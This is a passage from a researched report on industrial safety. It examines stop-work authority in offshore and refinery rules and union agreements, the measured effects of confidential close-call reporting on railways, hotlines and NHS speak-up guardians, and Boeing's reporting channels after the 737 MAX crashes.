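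The rule covers contractors' staff as well as the operator's own. Newcomers learn the stop-work procedure during orientation, and crews review it at every safety meeting. It must also appear in the written hazard analysis that crew members sign before a job. Operators have to post a notice explaining how to report unsafe conditions to BSEE, which has a hotline and accepts anonymous reports from anyone on board, including cleaners and cooks. Every three years an outside firm audits the whole safety programme. The audit's leader can't have ties to the operator, but other team members can be the operator's employees.

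Some commenters on the draft rule wanted stop-work programmes to remain voluntary, and pointed out that in past offshore accidents workers had hesitated to stop work because they feared reprisals. BSEE replied in the Federal Register (2013) that a mandatory programme was necessary to promote safety and to make everyone aware of their responsibility. This doesn't really address the fear, since workers still answer to the same supervisors under a federal rule. The rule requires companies to let people stop work "without fear of reprisal", but its stop-work section gives workers who suffer reprisals no way to recover their jobs or lost wages. BSEE can fine an operator whose programme breaks the rules, or begin to disqualify it from operating offshore.

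The Chemical Safety Board criticised the rule's wording in 2016, in findings reprinted in United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022). It considered the protection against reprisals too weak and objected to the requirement that danger be imminent. Operators control major hazards with several barriers, so that if one fails the others still hold. Losing one barrier may therefore not put anyone in imminent danger, but the board thought it should be enough to stop the job.

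These criticisms concern the rule's design and don't show whether crews now stop more dangerous jobs. The United Steelworkers noted in 2022 that there were few studies of American stop-work programmes of any kind. The offshore rule requires companies to keep records of training and restarts, but its stop-work section doesn't require them to tell BSEE how often anyone stopped a job. One commenter had proposed an independent, anonymous survey of each operator's workforce at least every three years, to check whether the new rights had become part of normal working life. BSEE saw value in the idea but left it for possible future rules.

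The stop-work section had not changed by mid-August 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. NIST (2026), the federal standards institute, reports that amendments in June changed other parts of the safety management rules, mainly to adopt newer editions of industry standards. BSEE's *2025 Regulatory Agenda Table* (2025) lists a planned third version of these rules.

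### California's refineries after Richmond

In August 2012 a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and the escaping oil caught fire. The state's new refinery safety rule, which took effect in 2017, required each refinery to develop stop-work procedures within 90 days, in consultation with employees and their representatives.

The rule divides the authority into three parts. Any worker, including contract workers, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Any worker may also recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut it down, partly or completely, because of a process safety hazard. That operator may then shut the unit down without asking refinery management.

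Under the rule, a contractor who thinks a unit is about to fail can only recommend a shutdown. This restriction makes sense because refinery units feed one another, and a hasty shutdown can upset the next unit, as happened at BP's Toledo refinery in 2022. The rule gives the decision to someone who knows the unit and is there at the time.

California defines danger more broadly than the offshore rule does. A process safety hazard is anything in the process that could cause a major incident, death or serious physical harm, whether or not it is imminent. The rule also creates a slower route for hazards like a thinning pipe, which workers may report anonymously. The employer must answer written reports within 30 days, dealing first with hazards that could kill or seriously injure someone.

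Refineries must document every recommendation to shut down, every shutdown and every written hazard report, along with the employer's response. An inspector could use these records to find out how often operators acted on a recommendation and whether the same hazard kept coming back. The records can't show how many hazards workers noticed but never mentioned.

### From stop to restart: Norco and the union's model

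Gerard Borne, a United Steelworkers member, led the union's efforts to develop a stop-work process with managers at Shell's refinery and chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana. The union credits that work with inspiring the general model it published in 2022 for other plants to adapt. Details at Norco itself may differ. From stop to restart, the model works like this:

1. A worker who sees a situation that could reasonably cause serious harm, and that nobody can promptly fix in the ordinary way, stops the job and contacts a union steward. If the danger involves a whole process, the worker recommends to a supervisor that it be stopped. Managers clear the area and keep others out.
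2. Everyone affected hears about the stop, and the supervisor, the steward and the safety committee become involved.
3. Managers and union representatives investigate together. Either side can bring in experts. The worker, the union and the employer must all be satisfied before the job restarts, or before managers give it to somebody else.
4. The company makes the corrections, and qualified people inspect them with both sides present.
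5. Once both sides agree, workers on every shift learn what has changed, and someone with the authority to restart the job does so.

The third step prevents a supervisor from giving the job to a more willing worker, which many refusal laws allow. The rest of the model covers records, training, disputes and public recognition for people who stop jobs. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator decides quickly. Nobody loses pay, even if the job turns out to have been safe.

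Companies have accepted parts of this. In a 2015 agreement, Chevron Phillips Chemical required a consensus among affected staff before work could resume. A 2018 agreement with the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs sends disputes straight to an arbitrator, who can order the company to correct an unsafe condition before the employee returns to the job.

The stop-work process that the union and the Delaware City refinery revised in 2021 gives managers more control. A worker stops the job and tells a supervisor and a steward. If they can't settle the matter, the department manager and the president of the local union assess it and report to the refinery manager. The published terms don't include arbitration, but they protect the pay of everyone affected by a stop and require the company to enter each case in an electronic system for a joint committee to review.

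| | Offshore rule, 2013 | California refinery rule, 2017 | United Steelworkers model, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger required | Imminent | Potential for death or serious harm | Could reasonably cause serious harm |
| Who may stop a whole process | Any worker, if the danger is imminent | The operator in charge of the unit | Managers, on a worker's recommendation |
| Who decides on restart | The person with ultimate work authority | Stop-work clause doesn't specify | Worker, union and employer together, or an arbitrator |
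| Do workers have a duty to stop? | Yes | No | No, and the union opposes one |
| Pay during a stop | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Protected |

The union's guide shows what workers negotiated. It gives no accident figures from Norco, Delaware City or any other plant that uses such a process, so it cannot show whether the same failures became less common.

### How people decide to stop

Researchers have mostly studied stop-work decisions by talking to workers or shadowing them, rather than by counting accidents. Weber and colleagues (2018), in "We Can Stop Work, But Then Nothing Gets Done", ran focus groups about what helps and hinders people who want to stop work. Workers worried about how others would react and whether anyone would find them credible. They disagreed about how risky a situation was, and their experience and job security affected whether they spoke up. Support from managers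 and colleagues made stopping easier, as did a written policy that workers could cite as their reason. Focus groups are good for discovering reasons like these, but people may not remember or admit what they did under pressure.

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) draws on three months that Havinga spent inside a water utility, where he could see the decisions as they happened. The paper relies mostly on six repair crews, ten workers in all, whom he accompanied in their trucks. He also interviewed supervisors and safety staff.

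The crews often stopped work. Workers who operated alone handed all or part of nearly half their jobs to another crew, and more than half of the observed days included at least one stop. The crews rarely thought of stopping as a safety decision. They stopped because another crew had better tools or more people, or because the job would outlast their shift or cut off many customers' water at dinner time. They told the office that assigned jobs what the next crew would need, and nobody asked them to justify stopping.

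Havinga and colleagues counted every job that a crew did not finish as planned, or considered not finishing, so these figures don't show that people readily stop when they are in danger. The utility could also send other crews, while an operator in a refinery control room can't hand an overflowing tower to a better-equipped crew. But the study suggests that stopping is easier when it is routine and there is another way to get the job done.

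Written procedures had little influence. Five of the six crews said that at least one of that day's checklists contained something impossible to do. They carried on because any other crew would have had the same problem. Havinga saw a checklist requirement lead to a stop only once, when a worker realised that a job was inside a railway corridor and called for a rail observer, but the worker already knew the requirement and hadn't opened the checklist.

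For his master's thesis, *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, Greenshields (2017) interviewed six people with experience of safety-critical industries in western Canada. He found that bureaucracy and the possibility of a reprimand made formal schemes counterproductive, and that workers achieved more by casually warning a colleague who was standing in the wrong place. Six interviews can't establish the title's claim that formal schemes generally fail, and casual warnings mostly suit hazards that one person can step away from.

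His finding suggests a problem with the union's model, which calls for a form after every stop, even one resolved in a few minutes. Without a record, the next shift may repeat the mistake. But if reporting a stop takes longer than the stop did, workers will probably avoid calling it a stop. A company could reduce this problem by asking for two lines about a minor stop and saving the full investigation for serious ones.

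### Why people carry on

Unclear signs of danger are a major obstacle to stopping work. The union notes that people often have to decide during an upset, with little time and incomplete information. A worker who stops the job has to defend a guess, while someone who continues can wait for more evidence. Written limits for when to shut down a particular machine or unit would help, but many workplaces don't have them.

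Workers can feel production pressure even when no manager is pushing them. At the water utility, crews were reluctant to leave customers without water or to give colleagues more work. They also disliked abandoning a half-finished job, because an open hole in the road is dangerous too. If a job was urgent and no other crew was free, they kept going. At a refinery, shutting down a major unit can cost a lot of money, and workers may believe that decision is management's to make. Some have reported hazards before without result and see no point in trying again.

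Contractors' workers can have less authority to stop work than a company's own employees, as well as less job security. In October 2007, painters working for a contractor were recoating the inside of a water tunnel at Xcel Energy's hydroelectric plant near Georgetown, Colorado. The solvent they were using to clean their equipment caught fire, and five of them died because the flames blocked the only way out. The contract gave Xcel's employees, but not the painters, the authority to stop unsafe work in the tunnel. Both the offshore rule and California's now cover contractors, but a legal right to stop work doesn't guarantee that those who use it will be hired again.

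Perhaps the least obvious obstacle is that workers can usually adjust the job instead of stopping, and because each adjustment seems sensible, they hardly consider it. One of Havinga's crews was using older equipment, which might damage the pipes, to look for a blockage near a house. They thought about handing the job to a crew with newer tools, but changed their plan to reduce the risk and continued. That may well have been the right choice, but a crew can make the same kind of choice when it has misunderstood the hazard, as the Deepwater Horizon crew did when it moved a failed pressure test to a different pipe.

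### Protection or blame

The best argument for stop-work authority is that when planning fails, the people beside the equipment may be the only ones who know, and they shouldn't have to find a manager before acting. A clear policy also gives them a rule to cite when a supervisor objects, which the workers in Weber's focus groups found useful. In 2014, the Chemical Safety Board told federal regulators that it supported considering a stop-work right for plants with highly hazardous chemicals.

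The board added that good planning prevents accidents more effectively. Its investigation of a February 1999 fire at Tosco's Avon refinery in Martinez, California, supports this. Workers were replacing a pipe on a tower while the unit was still running. Naphtha spilled onto the hot tower and ignited, killing four of them and seriously injuring a fifth. Tosco's managers said the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it.

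By then the crew and equipment were in place, a delay would have been expensive, and a worker might have had to contradict a supervisor's direct instructions. Managers could have avoided this by planning the job properly. A stop-work policy can make poor planning seem more acceptable, because somebody will supposedly speak up if things go wrong.

The most serious criticism of these policies is that they let employers blame workers for accidents, as Tosco's response also illustrates. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer whom the union quotes, argues that many companies require operators to intervene without specifying when, or without giving them the information they need. The policy then does little for safety but lets the company blame the operators afterwards. The Chemical Safety Board saw the same risk in the offshore rule, which makes stopping a "responsibility" as well as a right. Workers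 who fear blame may avoid looking closely at a dangerous job.

Removing the duty would answer much of this criticism. Under British offshore law, for example, safety representatives' powers don't impose duties on them. The union wants contracts to forbid employers from blaming workers who didn't stop work, and advises its members to reject words like "obligation".

A duty to stop work has some merit, though, because it may be easier to tell an angry supervisor "I have to stop this" than "I've decided to stop this". But a worker can get most of that benefit from a written limit that requires the job to stop, especially if the supervisor has a duty to enforce it. Employers would then have to decide in advance what is too dangerous, which is already their responsibility.

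### A hazard nobody has noticed

In January 2018, a gas well called Pryor Trust blew out in Pittsburg County, Oklahoma, about three and a half hours after the crew pulled the drill pipe out of it. The fire killed five workers in the driller's cabin, although the company had a written stop-work policy.

Heavy drilling mud was supposed to hold the gas down. If it didn't, the crew was supposed to notice gas or liquid entering the well and close the blowout preventer, a set of valves at the top of the well. Both barriers failed. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that stop-work programmes are an important last resort but are prone to fail at correcting broader hazards in a process.

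The right to stop work was of little use at Pryor Trust, as on Deepwater Horizon, because the crew did not recognise the danger. Workers can see a cracked trench wall, but the danger at Pryor Trust was deep underground, and the crew could detect it only by taking measurements and interpreting them correctly. Two accidents are too few to show how often this happens.

Companies can make the right to stop work more useful by linking it to observable conditions. For example, a drilling company could require the crew to stop and check the well whenever more fluid comes out than they pumped in, even if everyone feels confident. By the Chemical Safety Board's reasoning, the loss of any critical barrier would also trigger a stop. The water utility's experience suggests that such rules also need to specify what to do next and whom to call, because crews ignored requirements when nothing happened after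 they stopped.

Even so, a limit won't help if the instrument is wrong or nobody measures the right thing. A pipe that has been corroding for ten years needs an inspection programme. Stop-work authority can support that programme by letting an inspector keep a unit shut when its pipes are too thin, but it can't replace the measurements.

### Testing whether the right works

A signed policy and a wallet card show only that a company has announced the right to stop work. A site can run drills to find out whether people would use it. Supervisors could give a crew a simulated job with a missing permit or a failed barrier, then record how long it takes someone to stop the job, whether everyone else obeys and who authorises the restart. To test whether crews respond to hidden hazards, trainers could replay the instrument readings from a past accident without saying how it ended. Offshore operators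 already have to hold realistic emergency drills and review them, so they could add a stop-work decision with little difficulty.

Drills probably overstate people's willingness to stop work, because stopping a drill loses nobody any money and the crew knows the trainers are watching. Havinga and colleagues note that some assertiveness courses made people more willing to challenge their superiors in training exercises, but that researchers had not found that the wider crew training programmes improved safety. A failed drill reveals a problem, but a crew that shows it can recognise the danger in a drill may still keep quiet on a real job.

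Counting stops gives evidence from real work. The union recommends recording both threatened and completed stops, and whether each led to a change in equipment, staffing or work methods. A site should count stops by its own employees and by contractors separately. If contractors do half of the work but call only a tenth of the stops, they may not feel free to use the right. The most useful figure for judging recurrence is how often people stop work over a problem the company had supposedly fixed.

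The total number of stops is much less informative. It is as ambiguous as a count of reports, and it will miss the informal warnings Greenshields describes and the handovers Havinga saw. Setting a target would make the total even less reliable, because workers would soon report trivial stops to meet it.

A better test is to look for jobs that should have stopped but didn't. Suppose reviewers pick 200 recent jobs at random, including ones that ended well, and compare the permits, instrument records and crew accounts with the site's written limits. If 20 jobs went past a limit and crews stopped 5 of them, the stop rate in the sample is 25%. The site could not have calculated this from a count of stops alone. With only 20 relevant jobs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%, so a modest improvement the next year might be chance.

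Reviewers would have to choose the limits before looking at the results, or hindsight would make every accident look easy to prevent. They should also ask why the crew continued, but not use the answers to discipline anyone. If reviewers look for people to blame, crews will learn to write their records more guardedly, and the next sample will look better even though the work has not changed.

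## Measured effects of reporting channels in railways, companies and hospitals

Reporting channels are easier to study than stop-work rights because every report leaves a record that researchers can compare with later accidents, lawsuits or staff surveys. The best evidence comes from American railways, which adapted a scheme that pilots have used since 1976.

### The aviation scheme

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but it had no way of passing the warning to other airlines (NASA, 2021), so TWA never heard about the near miss.

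The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can punish pilots, so it was a poor choice to receive reports of their own mistakes. It asked NASA to collect them instead. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that NASA was a research organisation with no power to regulate or enforce. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) announced that NASA would receive and analyse the reports from 15 April that year.

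Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report incidents to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Anyone who reports within ten days gets limited immunity from FAA penalties, and NASA may not tell the FAA who they are. NASA had received more than 1.1 million reports by 2013. Flying became much safer over the decades in which they were filed, but aircraft, radar and training also improved, so the system's contribution is hard to isolate.

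### How the railways adapted it

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates American railways, began testing its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) in 2007. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works. For example, a driver might take a train through a switch set for the other track and damage the switch.

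1. The driver sends a report to an outside body, now NASA. Managers could discover this kind of damage themselves, so the driver must also tell them promptly to be protected from discipline.
2. NASA's analysts try to interview the driver, remove identifying details and send the report to a review team at the railroad.
3. The team, made up of union representatives, managers and an FRA inspector, keeps asking why the event happened. It might conclude that drivers could not easily see which way the switch was set.
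4. The team proposes a remedy, such as a reflective marker. Members can arrange some remedies with local managers, but senior managers decide on the expensive ones.

The railway scheme is more ambitious than aviation's because each railroad's review team tries to fix hazards on its own tracks, whereas NASA warns the whole aviation industry about them. But the team can't order senior managers to pay for the fixes.

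Immunity doesn't apply if the event injured someone or released hazardous materials, or if the employee broke the law deliberately, according to CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*. The government also has to cooperate, because drivers and conductors who break certain rules normally lose their certificates. For years the Federal Railroad Administration waived the requirement to revoke them for participating railroads. Its final rule, *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors*, makes those waivers part of its regulations.

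Protecting people's identities takes time. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* that NASA needs 30 to 90 days to process an ordinary report. NASA deliberately adds some of this delay to make it harder for managers to connect a report with a particular shift. It can now alert a railroad to an urgent hazard within about five days, but that is still too slow for a hazard like the shaking pipes at BP's Toledo refinery, where a pipe broke within half an hour.

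### Derailments at the pilot sites

Ranney and colleagues followed four pilots, at parts of Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak, for five years each. They compared accident records from before and during each pilot, surveyed and interviewed staff, and read the reports and remedies. The railroads asked for confidentiality, so the results identify sites by number.

| Site | What the researchers counted | Before or low use | With the scheme | Change | Comparison |
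|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments due to human error, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | Another site on the same railroad, with no significant change |
| 2 | Derailments caused by damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | Months of low use at the same site, most of them before the scheme |
| 3 | Yard derailments, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20%, narrowly missing statistical significance | Earlier years at the same site |
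| 4 | All derailments, per year | 22 | 15 | −32% | Areas outside the scheme, where derailments fell 40% |

Derailments at Site 4 fell by 32%, but they fell even further in areas outside the scheme. Without that comparison, the scheme would have looked like a success. Sites 2 and 3 had no outside comparison, so some or all of their improvement might also have happened anyway.

Site 1 has the most convincing result. The scheme's users reported many problems related to derailments, the railroad acted on them, and derailments fell there but not at the comparison site. But the comparison site started with less than half as many derailments per car, so it may have had less room to improve. The researchers also received data only on accidents that managers attributed to human error, so the result could be misleading if managers changed how they classified accidents over the years.

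At Site 2, the immunity seems to have helped directly. Crews who damaged a switch had sometimes tried to repair it themselves to avoid punishment, and a bad repair could derail the next train. Under the scheme, they told a manager, who had the switch fixed immediately. This prevented technical recurrence, since one damaged switch no longer caused a second accident. The review team also tried to stop crews from damaging switches, but crews kept damaging them.

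When reports of damaged switches stopped at Site 2, derailments returned to roughly their old rate, which makes it more likely that the scheme caused the improvement. But the numbers are small, with the monthly rates implying about 43 derailments in the low-use months and 25 in the others. Unusually heavy snow during the scheme probably hid part of the benefit, and the researchers estimated that derailments would otherwise have fallen by close to 50%.

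Injuries at Site 2 also fell by 18%, from 9.29 to 7.60 a month, while the team was carrying out remedies likely to prevent them. They rose again during a slow period of more than a year, partly because many team members had left at once. Injuries did not fall at Sites 3 and 4, and Site 1 did not provide the data.

The researchers chose a different measure for each site after seeing what workers had reported and what the railroad had done about it. This was sensible, because a fix such as a new switch marker won't prevent back injuries, but it also gave them several chances to find an improvement. They also defined "low use" of the scheme at Site 2 differently for derailments and injuries, which adds to this concern. The FRA paid for both the scheme and the evaluation, and Volpe, a transport department research centre, worked on both, although with separate teams.

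### Discipline, trust and the site with the most reports

Disciplinary hearings at Site 3 fell by 39%, from 3.3 to 2.0 a month. Ranney and colleagues calculated that the railroad avoided 89 hearings, which would have cost $890,000 at about $10,000 each. Staff at Site 1 estimated that hearings there fell by about 90%.

The saving is real but is little evidence of better safety. The scheme promises not to punish people for certain mistakes, so hearings would fall even if people made just as many mistakes. For the same reason, the researchers could not measure the effect on speeding, the most common subject of reports. They would normally have counted how many drivers lost their certificates, but reporting protected drivers from losing them.

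Trust improved at Sites 1 and 2, where the share of workers willing to submit a report rose from about half to 83%. At Site 4 the share fell from 82% to 62%, and those unwilling to report mostly said it was too much bother. Workers there still thought their supervisors had become fairer.

Site 4 also had more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site, a sign that workers there were afraid of managers. Many reports contained little detail, and some workers seemed to use the scheme mainly to avoid punishment. Management had introduced a harsher discipline system, and one worker lost six months of work over an offence connected with his report. The union did not help carry out the remedies.

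### Whether anyone checked the repairs

Multer and colleagues studied the scheme again between 2022 and 2024, after many more railroads had joined. They wanted to know whether it had reduced accidents, but found only one railroad, Metro-North in New York, that formally tracked its remedies and analysed the results. Review teams elsewhere relied on informal checks, such as asking colleagues or watching for similar reports.

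A railroad that doesn't track its remedies can't tell whether a hazard has come back after a repair. Multer and colleagues could at least classify 232 remedies by type. About 44% were administrative, such as new procedures or written notices, 27% were symbolic, such as signs, and only 16% involved engineering. A sign may be enough at a confusing junction, but workers can ignore a notice more easily than a physical barrier, and new staff may not have read it.

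The researchers also looked at an FRA analysis of accident rates. CBS News reported that accidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at railroads after they joined the reporting program, compared with 3% at other railroads over the same period. This comparison is limited because railroads chose whether to join, and most of those that did were passenger or smaller freight companies. Multer and colleagues found lower accident rates among participants in some cases but not consistently over time, and couldn't rule out the effects of other safety measures.

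### The large freight railroads

In February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed and caught fire in East Palestine, Ohio, forcing people within a mile to leave their homes. The following month, all the Class I railroads, the largest freight carriers, promised to join the scheme.

Two of them began partial trials. Norfolk Southern's covered about 1,000 workers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *USDOT and FRA Continue Pressing on Rail Safety* (2024), and BNSF Railway announced a one-year pilot for about 650 dispatchers. Kelley (2025) reported in August that 24 railroads were taking part in the scheme but that no Class I freight railroad had continued beyond a pilot. By then the FRA had closed a working group that had spent two years negotiating the terms.

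The companies complained that the scheme was slow, worked no better than their own programmes and could protect workers who kept breaking the rules. The long processing times support the first complaint. The concern about repeat offenders is also reasonable, though Site 4's experience suggests that harsher discipline can make reports less useful. The evaluators found the best freight result at Site 1, but that site later left the scheme because it did not believe a national database would protect its identity or the identities of its employees.

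The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a pilot of confidential close-call reporting at three terminals of one large freight railroad. Many workers did not trust the promise of confidentiality, and reports often lacked the detail reviewers needed. The pilot was due to last a year, like earlier safety initiatives that the company then dropped, but the railroad later extended it to about 18 months. The evaluation examined how the scheme was working and did not measure accidents.

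A reporting channel can prevent a failure at one site while leaving the same technical cause in place at others. Each terminal had its own review team, whose members knew the local tracks well but had little contact with the other teams. One team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it locally. When asked, its members agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but they hadn't proposed a wider correction. BP's safety monitor had a similarly narrow remit, covering only the company's refineries.

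In early 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require Amtrak and every Class I railroad to take part in the reporting scheme for two years, according to *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*. This requirement wouldn't ensure that workers trusted the scheme. Two years may also be too short, since the original pilots ran for five.

Amtrak's experience illustrates the risk of losing that trust. In April 2016 one of its trains hit a backhoe on the track near Chester, Pennsylvania, killing two workers. The unions had temporarily left the reporting scheme during a contract dispute, after Amtrak introduced a zero-tolerance policy on safety violations. Federal investigators found more than two dozen unsafe conditions and argued that a scheme like C3RS could have prevented the crash. They may be right, but they were judging a single accident and had no comparison to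 test their claim.

### Company hotlines, fines and lawsuits

Most companies' reporting lines deal mainly with fraud, harassment and theft. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotlines, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

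Stubben and Welch compared companies that used their reporting systems heavily with those that used them less. The study was not an experiment and had no comparison group of companies without hotlines. Companies with more reports faced fewer government fines and lawsuits and paid less for them, according to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre. In a 2018 Harvard Business Review article, Stubben and Welch reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in use, a fairly large difference between companies, was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlement costs over three years.

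Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, interpret a large number of reports as a sign that management is trying to deal with problems early. This interpretation is plausible. The study is good evidence that a busy hotline does not prove a company is badly run, but much weaker evidence that adding a hotline, or persuading people to use it, would reduce harm.

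Good management could produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Suppose well-run companies receive 20 reports per 1,000 employees and face 8 lawsuits each, while badly run ones receive 10 reports and face 12 lawsuits. The companies with more reports would have a third fewer lawsuits even if no report had prevented one. Lawsuits could also reduce reporting, because a company already in court may discourage employees from putting more complaints in writing.

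Legal costs are also an imperfect measure of harm. A company that hears about harassment may dismiss the harasser, which protects other employees. It may instead pay the victim to keep quiet, or deal with the problem before a regulator learns of it. Any of these responses could reduce fines and lawsuits.

Stubben and Welch's result doesn't necessarily contradict the experience of Site 4, where the most reports came with the least improvement. They also counted the amount of information in the reports as a sign of an active system, and Site 4's reports contained little. Employees there also had much more to gain personally from filing reports, since a report could save them from punishment.

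### Freedom to Speak Up Guardians in English hospitals

Between 2005 and 2009, many patients at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust in central England, suffered severe neglect. Staff raised concerns, but managers failed to act on them. Helene Donnelly, an emergency nurse, complained repeatedly that care was poor and waiting times were being falsified, and later said colleagues had threatened her. Robert Francis, the barrister who led the public inquiry, reported in 2013 that the trust had put finances and targets ahead of patients.

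Francis then reviewed how the National Health Service (NHS) treated staff who spoke up. In 2015 he recommended that every trust, an organisation that runs hospitals or other services, have an independent person staff could approach. The NHS made these Freedom to Speak Up Guardians compulsory the following year and set up a National Guardian's Office to train and support them.

A guardian listens to the member of staff, and together they agree how much to keep confidential and where to take the concern. The guardian usually passes it to a manager who can investigate, checks on progress and tells the person what happened. If managers do nothing, the guardian can go to the chief executive or the board. The role resembles an employee concerns programme, except that the guardian generally doesn't investigate. Trusts appoint and pay their own guardians, which weakens the guardians' independence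 from management, as with BP's ombudsman.

Staff brought about 7,000 cases to guardians in 2017–18 and more than 32,000 in 2023–24. The share that involved patient safety or the quality of care fell from about a third to under a fifth, but the number of these cases rose from roughly 2,000 to 6,000. Many of the rest concerned bullying or bad behaviour, which can affect patients too, because a nurse who fears a surgeon may not point out a mistake.

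The most detailed study, by Jones and colleagues (2022), combined a literature review, interviews with 87 guardians and case studies of six trusts. Guardians' time and resources varied widely between trusts, and many had too little of either to analyse patterns in their cases. Some found the work isolating and stressful. The study explains why the role could work well in one hospital and badly in another, but it did not estimate an effect on patient harm. It had no comparison group of hospitals without guardians, which would have been difficult to arrange because all the trusts had to appoint guardians at about the same time.

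The annual NHS staff survey shows little sign that trust grew as guardians received more cases. In both 2021 and 2023, about 62% of respondents said they felt safe speaking up about anything that concerned them. Only about half were confident that their organisation would address the concern. Guardians' cases rose by more than half over much the same period. The pandemic, staff shortages and strikes could have hidden an improvement, but the figures fit what happened at Davis-Besse, where employees apparently stopped raising problems because managers did not act on them.

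Having guardians does not guarantee a healthy culture. University Hospitals Birmingham, a large NHS trust, had them, but staff complaints still led to a review in 2023 by Mike Bewick, a former NHS medical leader. He judged the trust's care safe overall but warned that its corrosive culture could put patients at risk if it continued.

In July 2025 the government accepted a recommendation from another review, led by Penny Dash, to abolish the National Guardian's Office and move its functions elsewhere in the health system. Hospitals would keep their guardians. Abolishing the office could save money and reduce duplication, but guardians would lose a national body outside the trusts that they could turn to for support.

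### Why major accidents are missing

None of these studies measured whether a channel prevents disasters. The railway researchers mostly counted minor derailments in yards, Stubben and Welch counted legal problems, and the hospital figures cover cases and attitudes. Major accidents are so rare that five years of data from four railway sites can't show much about them.

Ranney and colleagues found that the monthly cost of human-error accidents at Site 1, adjusted for traffic, fell by 53%, although the fall was not statistically significant. They had excluded one month because a single derailment had caused more than $2 million of damage. Excluding an extreme value can make the usual pattern easier to see, but here it also removed the kind of accident that matters most from the analysis.

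Preventing small accidents may help prevent large ones if both have the same cause. A damaged switch can derail an empty wagon in a yard or a tank car full of chemicals. But the East Palestine derailment began with an overheated wheel bearing, a fault that might never be reported to a scheme only for drivers and conductors. Scott Bunten, a union official who helped run Norfolk Southern's pilot, thought that including every group of rail workers might help avoid another such accident. The scheme would then cover the mechanics who inspect bearings, though they would still have to notice the fault before the train left.

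## Boeing's reporting channels from the 737 MAX crashes to 2026

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time. A Boeing engineer had asked colleagues in a 2015 email whether this made MCAS vulnerable to a single sensor failure, but the company kept the design.

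Boeing spent the next few years adding ways for employees to raise safety concerns. These channels were in place by September 2023, when somebody at its factory near Seattle closed a panel in the side of a new 737 MAX without putting back the four bolts that secured it.

### Approving designs on the regulator's behalf

The FAA authorises employees of some manufacturers to do much of the checking of a new airliner on its behalf, an arrangement called delegated certification. Congress first allowed delegation in the 1920s, and a 2005 rule let qualified companies apply to run their own approval units. Boeing has had this authority since 2009.

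Suppose a Boeing engineer designs a bracket. A colleague in the approval unit checks the drawings and test results against the FAA's rules and, if they comply, approves the bracket on the FAA's behalf. In this role, the colleague legally represents the FAA and must act independently of Boeing, which still pays their salary. More than 1,000 Boeing employees had delegated roles when an expert panel reviewed the arrangement, according to the panel's FAA report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (February 2024).

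These employees, who act for the regulator, have more power than an ombudsman because they can withhold an approval that Boeing needs. That also gives managers who are behind schedule a reason to pressure them. Boeing surveyed its delegated employees in 2016, and the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published figures from the survey in 2020. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had this evidence two years before the first crash, but the survey doesn't show that pressure changed any decision about MCAS.

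### What Boeing built after the crashes

Boeing's directors made the first changes in 2019, when they set up a permanent committee on aerospace safety to oversee how the company designs, builds and supports its aircraft. The committee consists of directors, who can change company policy, whereas BP's outside panel could only advise. Boeing also had all its engineers report up to the chief engineer.

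That same year, Boeing launched Speak Up, an internal website where employees can confidentially report concerns about product safety, workplace safety, production quality or ethics. Delegated employees can also use it to report undue pressure.

In 2021 Boeing appointed a chief aerospace safety officer, who reports to the chief engineer, and separated the administration of the approval unit from the design engineers and business units. In 2022 it added an ombudsperson for delegated employees, a neutral adviser who helps them with any work-related concern. The role is therefore closer to that of an ombudsman who advises in confidence than to that of BP's ombudsman, who investigated concerns.

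### What employees told the expert panel

Congress had ordered the panel's review in a 2020 law passed after the crashes. The members, who included NASA specialists in human factors and safety culture, began work in March 2023 and finished in February 2024. They received more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions. They also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees, from line workers to senior executives and one Boeing director.

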